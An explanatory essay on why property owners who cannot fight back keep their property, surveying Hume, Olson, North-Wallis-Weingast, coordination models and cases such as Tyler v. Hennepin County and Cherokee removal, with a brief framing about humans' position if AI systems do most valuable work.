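# Does the law protect property owners who cannot fight back?

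## Two explanations of why weak owners keep their property

The security of property is the likelihood that owners will be able to keep and use what they own. It varies enormously between owners who look equally defenceless. A retired person in the United States who owns a house, commands no force and does no work that others depend on can expect to keep the house for life. The Cherokee Nation held its homeland in the southeastern states under treaties with the federal government, but in 1838 that government forced its people out and sent them beyond the Mississippi, as the National Park Service's *Cherokee Relations with US Government Before Removal* recounts. Neither owner could have stopped a determined state. One possible explanation is that protection depends on the owner's own power, and the retired person has more of it than appears. Another is that something else protects owners,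 and the Cherokee lacked that too.

In a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared living beside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. In his comparison, a retiree with few skills to sell mostly needs neighbours law-abiding enough to respect property. If AI systems come to do most of the valuable work, people in general will be in the retiree's position, and whether they keep what they own will depend on what protects retirees now.

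### What counts as property, and as taking it

Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, distinguishes possession, which is mere control of a resource, from property, which is a right backed by legal authority. A thief who takes a bicycle possesses it, but the person it was stolen from still owns it.

On one explanation, weak owners keep their property because the state protects it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, imagine that Taney owns a cabbage patch and that Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage. Marshall will get it unless the state intervenes. For Taney to keep his cabbages, the state has to decide that they are his and then enforce that decision, which is the expensive part. It also has to choose how strongly to protect them. Under what Calabresi and Melamed call a property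 rule, Marshall can have a cabbage only if Taney agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, Marshall can take one without Taney's consent if he pays a price set by an official body. Both rules apply to most houses. A neighbour who wants one has to bargain with the owner, while the government can force a sale through its power of eminent domain.

Expropriation means taking property without full compensation. It is total when the owner gets nothing, as when soldiers force a family off its farm without paying. It is partial when the owner gets some compensation, or keeps the asset but loses much of its value. Examples include a forced sale at a low price, a tax aimed at one group, and inflation that makes savings worth less. Partial expropriation is hard to identify because someone must judge what full compensation would have been.

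Geraldine Tyler, aged 94, owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties on her condominium in Minnesota. Hennepin County sold it for $40,000 and returned nothing to her. State law let the county share the extra $25,000 with the town and the school district, according to Taylor's *Seizure of proceeds of tax sale in excess of taxes owed constitutes a taking* (2023). In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that she had a valid claim to the surplus under the constitutional ban on taking private property without just compensation.

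It is not always clear whether an owner has been expropriated. The Pung family of Michigan lost a house over a tax debt of $2,241.93. The assessor had valued the house at $194,400, but it sold at auction for $76,008. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the county owed the family the auction price less the debt, $73,766.07, rather than the market value, at least where the county had run the sale fairly. The justices relied partly on history and partly on practical concerns, including that owners can generally avoid a tax sale and that a market-value rule would often make the government pay out more than it collected. This is reasonable as a rule for debt collection, but the house still sold for about $118,000 less than the assessor's figure. Whether that is a partial expropriation or only a bad auction depends on which price counts as the full one, and a researcher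 who counted only outright seizures would miss the case.

A politically weak owner holds property but has little force, few votes or allies, and little that others need. Bargaining power is the ability to harm others or withhold something they want, so both a man with a gun and the only surgeon in town have it. Groups can have power that their members lack. Pensioners, for example, may be weak individually but can vote as a group, so they are a less clear example of weak owners than they seem.

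### Rights on paper and rights that hold

Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, distinguish a legal right, which is authority under the law to make some choice about a thing, from an economic right, which is the expected ability to actually make that choice. The strength of an economic right is a probability, which thieves lower, as do deer and rabbits that get into a vegetable garden. Legal rights usually raise it, but a person can have either kind of right without the other. On this account, lacking a deed makes squatters less secure than legal owners only because they can expect less help from police and courts.

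In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But Georgia ignored the ruling, and no branch of the federal government enforced it. President Andrew Jackson wrote that the decision "has fell still born" (quoted in the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*).

Hodgson objects to calling mere control a "right" of any sort. He objects partly to the word itself, but he also argues that people obey the law because they think it moral or its makers legitimate, as well as from calculation, and that economists who look only at control overlook this. Barzel (2015), in *What are ‘property rights’, and why do they matter?*, replied that both of his own categories describe behaviour and that neither devalues the law.

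Officials' motives for respecting a title matter a good deal to weak owners. If officials respect a title only when they would face consequences for ignoring it, an owner who can't impose any needs someone else who can. If officials also respect it because it is the law, the title itself gives the owner some protection. Georgia's officials evidently felt little obligation to follow the law in 1832, but that doesn't mean a county treasurer in Minnesota feels none today.

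### The rival explanations

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the view that owners are protected by their own power. In *Of Justice*, part of a book published in 1751, he imagines a species living among humans that is rational but too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone feel its resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He reasons that rules of property exist because they are useful to those who follow them, and that people who can take whatever they like without suffering for it gain nothing from restraint.

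Hume puts animals in this position. He adds that Europeans were tempted to think they stood in the same relation to American Indians, and so threw off "all restraints of justice". Women are a harder case for him. He says men are strong enough to stop women from owning anything, and in many nations they do, but women commonly break up the men's alliance through social skill and charm. This is still bargaining power, because women have something men want. Protection by an owner's own power therefore includes any case where taking the property would leave the taker worse off, whether through a fight or through the loss of the owner's work and goodwill.

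The weak point in the argument is that Hume's creatures are a separate species and none of them can resist, whereas a bedridden man in Edinburgh lives under the same rules as people who can fight, and those rules don't mention strength. Hume himself gives reasons for having such rules: people work harder when they can keep what they produce, and trade more when they can count on promises. Neither reason requires every owner to be able to fight back. The other explanations all start from roughly this point.

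Precedent protects weak owners when other owners oppose a taking because they fear they will be next. A rule that applies to all owners can protect the weak even when nobody is afraid, provided that suspending it for one group does wider harm, because courts have to compromise their standards and lenders start to doubt other titles. The Tyler ruling relied partly on a general rule of this kind. Minnesota let homeowners keep the surplus when a bank foreclosed, and let taxpayers keep it when the state collected overdue income tax. The justices held that the state could not stop recognizing the same interest only where the state itself would have to pay.

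Weak owners may keep their property because a patron, a stronger party, defends them out of interest, kinship or affection. They may also keep it because those who could take it do not want to, since they care what happens to the owner. Hume thinks this kind of care dissolves property, because people in a close family stop distinguishing their own belongings from each other's. If so, care protects the owner without protecting the owner's title, and loving relatives may sell the house of someone who has only care to rely on, believing that the sale is for the owner's own good.

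These explanations can operate together, and in Tyler's case they probably did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Realtors filed briefs supporting her. Neither had any obvious stake in one Minneapolis condominium, but both wanted the legal rule that a win would establish. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, also filed a brief. It is unclear from the case whether AARP was acting as a patron or exercising the collective power of older people.

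### What each explanation predicts

It helps to write down the taker's choice. Let V be what the property is worth to the taker and P the cost that the owner can impose. Let O be the cost that comes from elsewhere, whether from frightened fellow owners, a patron or the trouble of breaking a general rule. Let C be the taker's own reluctance, from conscience or affection. The taker goes ahead when

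V > P + O + C

A politically weak owner has a small P. If an owner's own power explains everything, then O and C must also be small, or must shrink when P does. The two alternatives explain why weak owners keep their property mainly by O or mainly by C, and their predictions differ when circumstances change.

| Protection rests on | The owner's power falls | The property rises in value | The owner's group is easy to single out |
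|---|---|---|---|
| Own power | Taking follows | Taking follows, from the weakest owners first | Little difference if power stays the same |
| Precedent | No change while other owners feel exposed | Safe until the prize outweighs their opposition | Much less safe |
| A general rule | No change | A forced sale at an official price is likelier than seizure | Less safe, because an exception is easy to draft |
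| A patron | No change, unless the patron wanted the owner's services | The patron may turn taker | Depends on the patron's ties to the group |
| Care | No change, or more help | More temptation, but no automatic loss | Less safe if the powerful do not feel for the group |

The best test of the own-power explanation ought to be what happens when owners lose power. If they lose their weapons, votes or jobs and still keep their property for a generation, that is strong evidence against the explanation. A few years would be much weaker evidence, since habits and institutions can outlast the power that built them. The test also requires measuring power separately from the outcome. Inferring that pensioners are powerful because they keep their houses makes the explanation true by definition.

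Any kind of protection can fail if the property's value, V, rises far enough, so smaller rises are more informative. Protection by precedent should survive a modest rise in the value of one weak owner's land, because fellow owners fear for their own holdings, whose value may not have changed. But protection by the owner's own power should fail if that owner was only just worth leaving alone before the rise.

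If visible minorities lose their property more often, that fits protection by precedent, but it equally fits selfish takers facing owners whom nobody protects. *On the theory of ethnic conflict* (Caselli and Coleman, 2013) models a group deciding whether to fight for a resource. If the group wins, the losers may try to pass as members and share the gains. Ethnic markers keep them out. Passing is easier in a homogeneous society, so conflict is less likely there. The group considers only how many people will share the gains, and nobody in the model needs to fear being next.

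Birth dates make old people extremely easy to identify, but nearly everyone expects to become old. If precedent is what protects the old, that expectation should matter more than how easily they can be identified.

### Owners with nothing worth taking

The evidence is most likely to mislead when V is small. Suppose a historian finds a hundred powerless communities that held their land undisturbed for a century. If the land was poor, the inequality fails whatever the values of O and C, and the communities were safe because their land was not worth taking. In that case, their safety is not strong evidence against Hume.

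The same problem arises in the history of Indigenous people in the United States. Most of the roughly 8,000 Indigenous people in Michigan refused to move west in the 1830s, and only 651 went. Those who stayed were hardly stronger than the Cherokee, who lost their land in Georgia. Settlers wanted Michigan less than Georgia, where prospectors had found gold in 1829.

The same mistake is possible on a larger scale. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical territory of each tribe that could be documented in the contiguous United States with the land it holds now. The total area fell by 93.9%, and 42.1% of the tribes have no recognised land. Anyone who studied only today's reservations would leave out those tribes and see only the land that was left after the rest was taken.

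Farrell and colleagues cite historical accounts in which governments deliberately moved tribes to land they thought less desirable, and they find that present-day tribal lands are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. Oil had little value to officials in the 1830s, who were not steering tribes away from it, so this figure is better evidence of what tribes ended up without than of what officials intended. The results for farming are mixed, since the present lands are lower and flatter than the old ones but get about 23% less rain.

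Case histories are likely to contain too many losses, because seizures produce lawsuits, petitions and books, while an owner who keeps her cottage for forty years may appear only in a land register. This bias gets less attention than the opposite one, in which surveys of surviving owners contain too few losses. A long list of robbed minorities or undisturbed smallholders is weak evidence without knowing how much the property was worth to the people who could have taken it. The most useful cases are those in which only one factor changed, either because a weak owner's land suddenly became valuable or because a strong owner became weak while the land kept its value.

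## Models in which protection follows the owner's power

Hume's imagined creatures keep only what humans let them keep. Economists have modeled this idea mathematically, mostly by assuming that everyone who could take property is selfish and that nobody else objects. These assumptions set O and C to zero in the taker's choice. Such a model can show that self-interest would be enough to produce some pattern, such as rulers leaving useful subjects alone, but not that it did produce that pattern in any real country.

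### Strength alone

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes the simplest of these models, called the jungle. It ranks everyone by strength and lets the stronger of any two people take whatever the weaker one has. The stronger person loses nothing by taking, and the weak cannot form alliances. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by someone weaker.

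Suppose three people can each use only one of three houses, which are by a lake, on a hill and in a marsh. The strongest person takes the lake house. The next strongest also wanted it but settles for the hill house, and the weakest gets the marsh house. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists and that, under standard assumptions, it is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, though it can leave the weakest person badly off.

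That person is safe as long as nobody else wants the house. If drainage makes it the best of the three, the strongest moves in, the next strongest takes the lake house, and the weakest ends up on the hill. The weakest still has a house, but only because there are enough houses for everyone and nobody can use two. In Hodgson's terms, this is possession without property. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that if people could consume without limit, the strongest would take everything.

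The jungle model leaves out two things that might protect a real owner. A taker usually has to give something up to take property, and the owner may keep producing things the taker wants.

### Why a bandit settles down

The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on future production. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the army of one called White Wolf. Warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the money for themselves, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

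Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will get it. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit, who stays and keeps other thieves out, can collect every year, so he does better by taking a share and leaving people a reason to work. He raises the tax rate until any further increase would reduce production enough to lower his revenue. He also spends on public order and other public goods when they pay for themselves. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will keep spending until his last dollar adds only three dollars to that income. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Ranchers don't keep unproductive cattle for long, which suggests that the bandit has little reason to protect people who produce nothing.

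The ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. With only a year left, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, repudiating his debts and printing money. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish a king a long life, and why they often favoured dynasties, since a king who cares about his heirs plans further ahead.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubts that real dictators behave like this. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power, or something odder, rather than revenue. He adds that a settled ruler has more to lose, and so may fight harder against reforms that would make his subjects rich and free enough to overthrow him. If Cowen is right, being productive protects owners only against a taker who wants what they produce.

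Olson's argument also leaves room for protection that doesn't depend on the owner's own power. His ruler wants subjects to invest, and they invest less if they fear expropriation, so he might spare an owner who produces nothing in order to reassure the ones who do.

### When seizure pays

An owner's power has two parts, the ability to resist seizure and the ability to withhold work the ruler values. Suppose a ruler is considering seizing an asset worth 100, and the owner's resistance would cost the ruler 70. The owner also does work worth 2 a year to the ruler, and would stop working after a seizure. At an interest rate of 5%, 2 a year forever is worth 2 / 0.05 = 40 today. Seizure yields 100 - 70 = 30 and leaving the owner alone yields 40, so the ruler protects the owner.

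| Situation | Yield from seizure | Value of the owner's work | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs 70 and the owner works | 100 − 70 = 30 | 40 | Protect |
| Fighting costs only 20 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 40 | Take |
| The owner's work becomes worthless | 100 − 70 = 30 | 0 | Take |
| The ruler expects only ten more years in power | 100 − 70 = 30 | About 15 | Take |

At the start, the owner's power is 110, with 70 from resistance and 40 from work, against a prize of 100. Protection requires both, so an owner who becomes a rentier, living on income from property and supplying no labour, can lose the asset despite resisting as fiercely as before. An owner who hasn't changed can also lose it if the ruler's prospects get worse. A ruler who can sell the asset for its full 100 benefits from protecting it only if they expect to last about 29 more years.

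The example assumes that the owner can refuse to work. A ruler who could seize the asset and then force the owner to keep working would gain 30 and keep the 40 as well. The example also treats seizure as all or nothing, although a modest tax might provoke neither a fight nor a strike. "Protect" here means only that the ruler doesn't take the whole asset.

If the owner is a retired person who does no work for the ruler and cannot fight, the ruler gains 100 by seizing the property and nothing by holding back. The example therefore leaves out whatever protects retirees' houses, whether that is votes or other people.

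### Promises to an owner in decline

Suppose the cost of fighting the working owner will fall from 70 to 20 over the next ten years. The ruler has no reason to seize the asset today and might sincerely promise never to do so. But in ten years seizing it will yield 80, compared with 40 from leaving it alone, and nobody will be able to hold the ruler to the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the stronger party will later gain by breaking it. Olson points out that an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge.

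An owner who expects this may sell, leave or fight now, while fighting would still cost the ruler 70. James Fearon and other political scientists use the same reasoning to explain wars. Powell (2006) argues that commitment problems can be the main cause of a conflict, even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson apply the idea to the poor of nineteenth-century Europe, who could threaten revolution in a crisis but could not keep the threat up. The rich could offer them money, but *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* explains that a problem arises when the rich cannot hand over enough at once and the threat may fade before they have paid the rest. Suppose a revolution is worth 50 to the poor, and the rich can afford to pay 10 a year. If the threat will last only a year, a promise of five yearly payments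 is worth only 10, because the rich will stop paying once the threat has passed.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave the poor the vote to make the promise of future redistribution credible. Voters could set future taxes themselves, so redistribution no longer depended on the threat of unrest. On this account, a group can turn a brief period of strength into lasting protection, but only while the strength lasts. That protection is still a form of power, since votes can remove a government, and elites do not offer it to a group that never threatens them.

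Commitment problems can also keep bad rules in place. Extractive institutions let a small group take the income and assets of the rest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize partly for explaining why rulers sometimes choose such institutions and why the institutions last. Economists have tested parts of this theory against the history of colonial rule.

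### Law among the strong

In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2006) trace property law to a commitment problem between armed men. They imagine two specialists in violence who live near each other. Both would gain from peace, but the first to put down his weapons risks being killed.

In their solution, both men stay armed, but each recognizes the other's right to the land, labour and capital that he controls. These produce more in peacetime, and if the extra income that a war would destroy is large enough, each can believe that the other will keep the peace. The agreement divides the labourers between the two men, along with the land and capital, but the labourers are not parties to it.

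The two leaders then bring in others. They might give one merchant the sole right to trade across the border, and the merchant's profits give him a reason to keep them in power. Priests, teachers and officials get privileges too. These privileges are valuable only because most people don't have them, so if the coalition let everyone in, its members would lose their reason to support it. North and colleagues call this a limited access order. They think most people have lived in one for the last ten thousand years, and that most still do.

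Within such an order, members of the elite have fairly secure property because they can threaten to leave the coalition. North and colleagues argue that non-elites cannot rely on the state's promises, whatever the constitution says, because they cannot make that threat. Non-elites respond by investing less. They also hide what they have, work slowly, or attach themselves to a patron who gives them "a modicum of protection".

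Even the elite's holdings are secure only while the balance of force holds. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) argues that any shock that changes who could use violence can force the elite coalition to renegotiate who gets what, and that renegotiation can fail and lead to war. This model clearly predicts that property follows power among people who are already strong.

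North and colleagues name three conditions that make it possible, though not certain, that a society will leave this arrangement. The first is the rule of law for elites, which means that courts bind members of the elite and treat those of the same rank alike. The law can still favour an earl over a merchant.

Elites also need organizations, including the state, that outlive their members. Roman emperors left wills that disposed of their property and sometimes named an heir, but their successors routinely ignored these wills and occasionally killed the heir. Medieval lenders risked losing their money when a king died, because the new king often felt no obligation to repay the old king's debts. England dealt with this by making the king-in-parliament, a body that does not die with the king, responsible for the debt.

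The hardest condition to meet is political control of the military. In most limited access orders, several factions keep their own troops because a faction that disarmed would be at the mercy of one that hadn't. To put all the troops under one authority, the elite has to agree on when that authority may use them. The elite's unarmed members also need enough wealth and organization to punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

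All three conditions are about what members of the elite can do to one another. In this theory, law begins by protecting them from one another, and an owner outside the elite could live through the whole process without getting any protection.

### Adding bandits to the coalition

North and colleagues take it for granted that violent men want to join the coalition. A formal model by van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel (2015), in *The economics of the limited access order*, lets them choose. Each can join the elite, which taxes producers at an agreed rate, or become a bandit and take everything from the producers he controls. If e of them join the elite and b become bandits, the share of output that the elite controls is

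θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + bᵐ)

Here θ is the elite's advantage from being better organized, and m, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much numbers matter in a fight. After each man chooses to join the elite or become a producer, the elite sets its tax and the producers decide how hard to work. The members of the elite then fight over the proceeds. Men keep changing occupations until both pay the same.

In the model, the producers have no weapons or votes, so they can respond to a tax only by working less. If 1% more effort produces α% more output, the elite's best tax rate is 1 − α. The elite takes nearly everything when α is close to zero, but holds back when α is high because a high tax would discourage so much work that its revenue would fall.

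But low taxes also leave more output under the control of bandits. Suppose θ = 2, m = 0.5 and there is no struggle within the elite. When α is 0.25, the tax is 75%, about 69 of every 100 violent men join the elite, and the elite controls three-quarters of output. When α is 0.75, the tax is 25%, but being in the elite pays so badly that 80 of every 100 violent men become bandits, who control half the output and take all of it. Producers do best when α is somewhere in the middle, a result Van Besouw and colleagues reached by calculating many cases, not by a general proof.

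As α falls towards zero, the tax approaches 100%. Rentiers are close to that extreme because their income arrives whether or not they work. But the model holds land and capital fixed. In practice, owners of capital can let buildings decay or move money abroad, which gives them some of the power that workers get from being able to work less. Owners of bare land have much less of this power.

### How law reached everyone else

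These models explain fairly well why strong people respect each other's property and why rulers spare useful subjects. They explain less well why the law came to cover people like Geraldine Tyler, who belonged to no ruling coalition but had a good legal claim against her county.

Olson explains well how the English elite got its rights. After the civil wars, no faction could defeat all the others. The Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 left the factions sharing power through Parliament, with an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another. But Olson calls the spread of the vote "too long a story to tell here" and only suggests that excluded groups made use of the profitable dealings that enfranchised people had with them, and of the resources it would take to suppress them.

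North and colleagues go further, arguing that elites sometimes widen access because they benefit from it. In the 1810s Massachusetts taxed bank capital to keep new banks out. The state then found that the tax brought in more than the dividends on its own bank shares, so it sold the shares and let new banks open freely. By the early 1830s the tax supplied over half of its revenue. War can also widen access when a state needs ordinary people as soldiers and gives them political rights in return. North and colleagues say researchers still need to trace how these mechanisms work in each country.

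Van Besouw and colleagues leave the change out of their model. In a later article, *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (2016), van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw criticize North's theory for considering only organizations that depend on the state, and they add organizations that people build from the bottom up. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the change by the threat of revolution.

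In all of these answers, the newcomers can offer or threaten something. This fits bankers, soldiers, organized townspeople and angry crowds, but not people who could do neither.

North and colleagues hint at how the powerless might gain protection. Once an elite has built courts for itself, they argue, it can extend them to a few more people at relatively low cost. Corporate charters spread in this way. Early charters gave favoured groups a privilege, but in the nineteenth century Britain, France and the United States began to grant a charter to any citizen who met minimum requirements. Such a rule covers applicants who are useless to the elite along with useful ones, without officials having to tell them apart. But the useless applicants' protection then comes from the rule and not from any power of their own. North and colleagues explain why an elite might find it profitable to write such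 a rule, but not what would stop it from later adding an exception for people it doesn't need.

Even in the jungle, a powerless person can do better than strength alone would suggest. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) keeps the ranking by strength but makes taking costly. In its example, two people have 100 each, or 110 each if they cooperate. The stronger prefers to take 80 from the weaker at a cost of 40, which leaves him with 140 and his victim with 20.

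Then a third person arrives who is stronger than both. Large thefts cost disproportionately more than small ones, and robbing someone who has just robbed somebody else costs less. The newcomer takes 40 from each of the others, who cooperate and each keep 70. The middle person no longer robs the weakest, because the newcomer would respond by taking 120 from him, leaving him with only 20. So the weakest person now has 70 instead of 20, without having gained any power.

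The newcomer is a thief who protects the weakest only as a side effect of choosing whom to rob. In the example, he takes 80 from two people who have robbed nobody, and he doesn't care how much comes from each. If he took all 80 from the weakest, that person would keep 30.

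## Models in which other people's interests protect the powerless

In the jungle model, a stronger thief left the weakest person better off by accident. In other models, bystanders have a more dependable reason to protect a powerless owner. They are still selfish, and a robbery next door doesn't directly harm them, but they fear what it may lead to. If these models are right, O can be large in the taker's choice even when P, the cost the owner can impose, is zero.

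### A ruler and two groups

The political scientist Barry Weingast, one of North's co-authors, developed the best-known of these models. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) argues that officials respect rights only when it is in their interest, and that citizens have to coordinate to give them that interest. In his game, a ruler can rob group A or group B, and a robbery fails only if both groups resist.

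Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a version with numbers. A robbery costs the victims 6 but gives the ruler only 3, because half of what he takes goes to waste. He can pass 1 of his 3 to the other group to buy its consent. Suppose also that resisting costs a group 1, and that a ruler who meets joint resistance ends up worse off than if he had robbed nobody. If he robs B and gives A a share, the results are:

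| Response to the robbery of B | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody resists | +2 | +1 | −6 |
| Only B resists | +2 | +1 | −7 |
| Only A resists | +2 | 0 | −6 |
| Both resist | Loses | −1 | −1 |

If the groups face the ruler only once, A does better by consenting, whatever B does. B expects this and doesn't resist either. B loses 6, although the two groups could have stopped the robbery at a loss of 1 each.

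Now suppose the situation recurs every year, and everyone values next year's gains and losses at 90% of this year's. A loss of 1 in every future year is as bad as a loss of 9 today. In one equilibrium, each group defends the other because a group that fails to help loses its own protection. If A consents to the robbery of B, the ruler will rob A from next year onwards, and B will consent to that. A would gain 1 today and lose the equivalent of 54 later. It would lose only 1 by resisting, so it resists, and the ruler foresees this and robs nobody.

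In another equilibrium, the ruler robs B every year with A's consent. A collects 1 a year, and B has no way to make A give it up. Both groups are as strong as they were in the peaceful equilibrium. Only their expectations differ, so B's strength alone doesn't determine whether B keeps its property.

Whether A defends B depends on whom the ruler would rob if the groups stopped defending each other. Let q be the chance that he would settle on A. A would then expect 1 − 7q a year, since it gains 1 if B is the victim and loses 6 if A is. Consenting today is worth 1 + 9(1 − 7q) to A, while resisting is worth −1. A therefore defends B only if q is above about 17%, so a group that feels sure it will never be the victim has no selfish reason to help.

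The ruler can also exploit repeated interaction. If A helps B, the ruler can target A next and gamble that B won't return the favour. Cason and Mui point out that this threat can deter even a group that dislikes the robbery enough to give up its share from helping. Leaders in their experiments did target groups that had helped a victim.

The game also leaves out the owners who most need protection. Neither A nor B is powerless, because the ruler cannot rob one without the other's consent. In an earlier working paper, *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform*, Weingast sorted groups by how much a government needs them. A government has to please the groups whose support keeps it in power, can neglect supporters it could do without, and tends to tax groups outside its coalition. If there were also a group C whose resistance made no difference, the ruler, A and B could agree to rob it.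 The game explains how people who are weak separately can protect themselves together, but C would need some other protection.

### Law without police

Law might protect an owner who cannot fight back if the people who enforce it for their own benefit need rules that also cover that owner. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) ask what law would look like if private parties had to enforce it without a government's help.

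In one model, two buyers pay a seller in advance, and the seller occasionally gets a chance to cheat one of them. Suppose each order costs 100, and the seller can save 60 by delivering something worthless. If only the victim refuses to buy next time, the seller loses a profit of 40, which is worth 36 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers refuse, the loss is worth 72 today, which is more than the seller saves by cheating.

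The other buyer therefore has to give up a purchase on a stranger's behalf. Hadfield and Weingast assume that she does not care about the stranger or about fairness. She joins the boycott because staying out would show that she no longer thought the rules worth enforcing. After that, nobody would expect a joint boycott, and the seller could safely cheat her too.

The buyers also need to agree on what counts as cheating, but a delivery three days late might ruin one business and make no difference to another. Some institution, such as a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, therefore has to decide which conduct is wrongful, although it needs no power to punish anyone.

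Several familiar features of law follow from the need to keep these volunteers. The rules have to be general because a buyer won't make sacrifices for a system that ignores her own likely complaints. Nobody knows what those complaints will be, so abstract rules attract more support than rulings on particular cases. The rules have to be public so that people can tell whether a buyer who stayed out of a boycott has given up on the system or just read the rules differently. They also have to be stable because a boycotter makes a sacrifice now in return for protection later.

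North and colleagues did not explain what would stop an elite from adding an exception to its laws for people it doesn't need. Hadfield and Weingast give part of an answer: the law would lose its enforcers' support if an exception made them doubt that it still protected them, but not if the exception affected none of them. They acknowledge this limit by adding a third buyer to their model. If a boycott by two buyers is still enough to deter the seller, the rules need not protect the third, who could be a peasant while the others belong to the elite. The peasant gets protection only if the others might need the peasant's help, for example because the seller will be able to supply only two of the three next time and nobody knows which two.

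Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order could sustain itself once it existed. They don't explain how the buyers would settle on one set of rules, and a set that left out the peasant could be just as durable.

### How much fear a precedent has to create

Suppose a strong owner has property worth 1,000 and would gain 20 by robbing a weak owner. The robbery may weaken the general habit of respecting property, and so raise the chance that someone will take everything the strong owner has. A selfish owner refrains only if that chance rises by more than 2 percentage points, because at 2 points the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, the same as the gain.

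Fear of precedent works best where property is already fairly safe, because what matters to an owner is how much a robbery would increase his own risk. An owner who lives among thieves may face a 30% risk of losing everything, but one more robbery will hardly change that risk, so he has little reason to set a good example.

Two points is a large increase for a single robbery, and the increase would usually be far smaller in a big country. The same arithmetic applies to arguments that far stronger AI systems would respect human property for fear of setting a precedent. If precedent protects weak owners, it probably does so more through the other people a robbery endangers than through the robber's own caution.

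Suppose fifty owners have 1,000 each. One of them could rob an outsider of 20, but this would raise every owner's risk of losing everything by half a percentage point. The robber would gain 20 and lose 5 on average, so he wants to go ahead. The other forty-nine would also lose 5 each, or 245 altogether, and gain nothing. They have good reason to stop him, and he cannot buy them off with 20. The owners as a group lose more than the robber gains if the risk rises by more than 0.04 percentage points, while the robber himself loses on balance only if it rises by more than 2.

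Between 0.04 and 2 points, the outsider is safe only if the other owners act. Each would rather leave that to the rest, just as each of Hadfield and Weingast's buyers would rather keep shopping. If all fifty take 20 each from outsiders, everyone shares the proceeds and the threshold goes back up to 2 points.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who is tempted not to pay his supporters once they have helped him win. He needs a court or council where supporters can judge together how he treats each of them. If he cheats one, the others learn of it and have reason to worry that he won't pay them either.

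Sharing power more widely can also protect property. In *A model of equilibrium institutions* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2010), those in power choose the rules that benefit them most. When people can make private investments that a government could seize, power ends up with a larger group, which can commit itself to protecting property. But everyone in the model starts out identical, so it leaves out the differences that might make one group a safe target.

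### Where the robbery can stop

Suppose that robbing the weak would raise the risk to the owner with 1,000 by 3 percentage points. His expected loss of 30 would exceed his gain of 20, so he refrains. Now suppose that the victims all have a mark that no strong owner has or could acquire, and that everyone expects only people with the mark to be robbed. The added risk falls to 0.1 percentage points and the expected loss to 1, so he now gains by robbing them, even though nobody's wealth or strength has changed.

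Any homeowner can fall behind on property tax, so the rule that let Hennepin County keep the surplus from the sale of Geraldine Tyler's home threatened homeowners in general. Georgia's laws against the Cherokee gave white landowners much less reason to fear for their own titles.

Even without a visible mark, robbers may be able to foresee where they would stop. Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), using a model in which any coalition with more than half of the total power can shut out everyone else. If three people have power of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could rob the third, but the stronger of the two would then rob the weaker. The weaker member of each pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three are safe, including the weakest.

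If a fourth person with power of 1 joins, the original three can rob the newcomer without fear, because they know they are stable as a group of three. They could also rob a newcomer with power of 10, since their combined power is 12. Here the newcomer's strength matters less than whether the robbers can trust each other afterwards.

In *The logic of commitment*, Gowder (2016) finds the same kind of division in history. He argues that law lasts when it serves the people whose help is needed to hold officials to it. In ancient Athens those people were the male citizens, and the law treated rich and poor citizens as legal equals. It did not extend that equality to women, slaves or resident foreigners, who lacked the power to insist on it. Gowder sees a similar pattern in the United States under slavery and, to a lesser extent, under Jim Crow, and calls it "the rule of law for whites only". In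 his view, law helps groups that already have power act together to defend it, but it cannot give power to people who have none.

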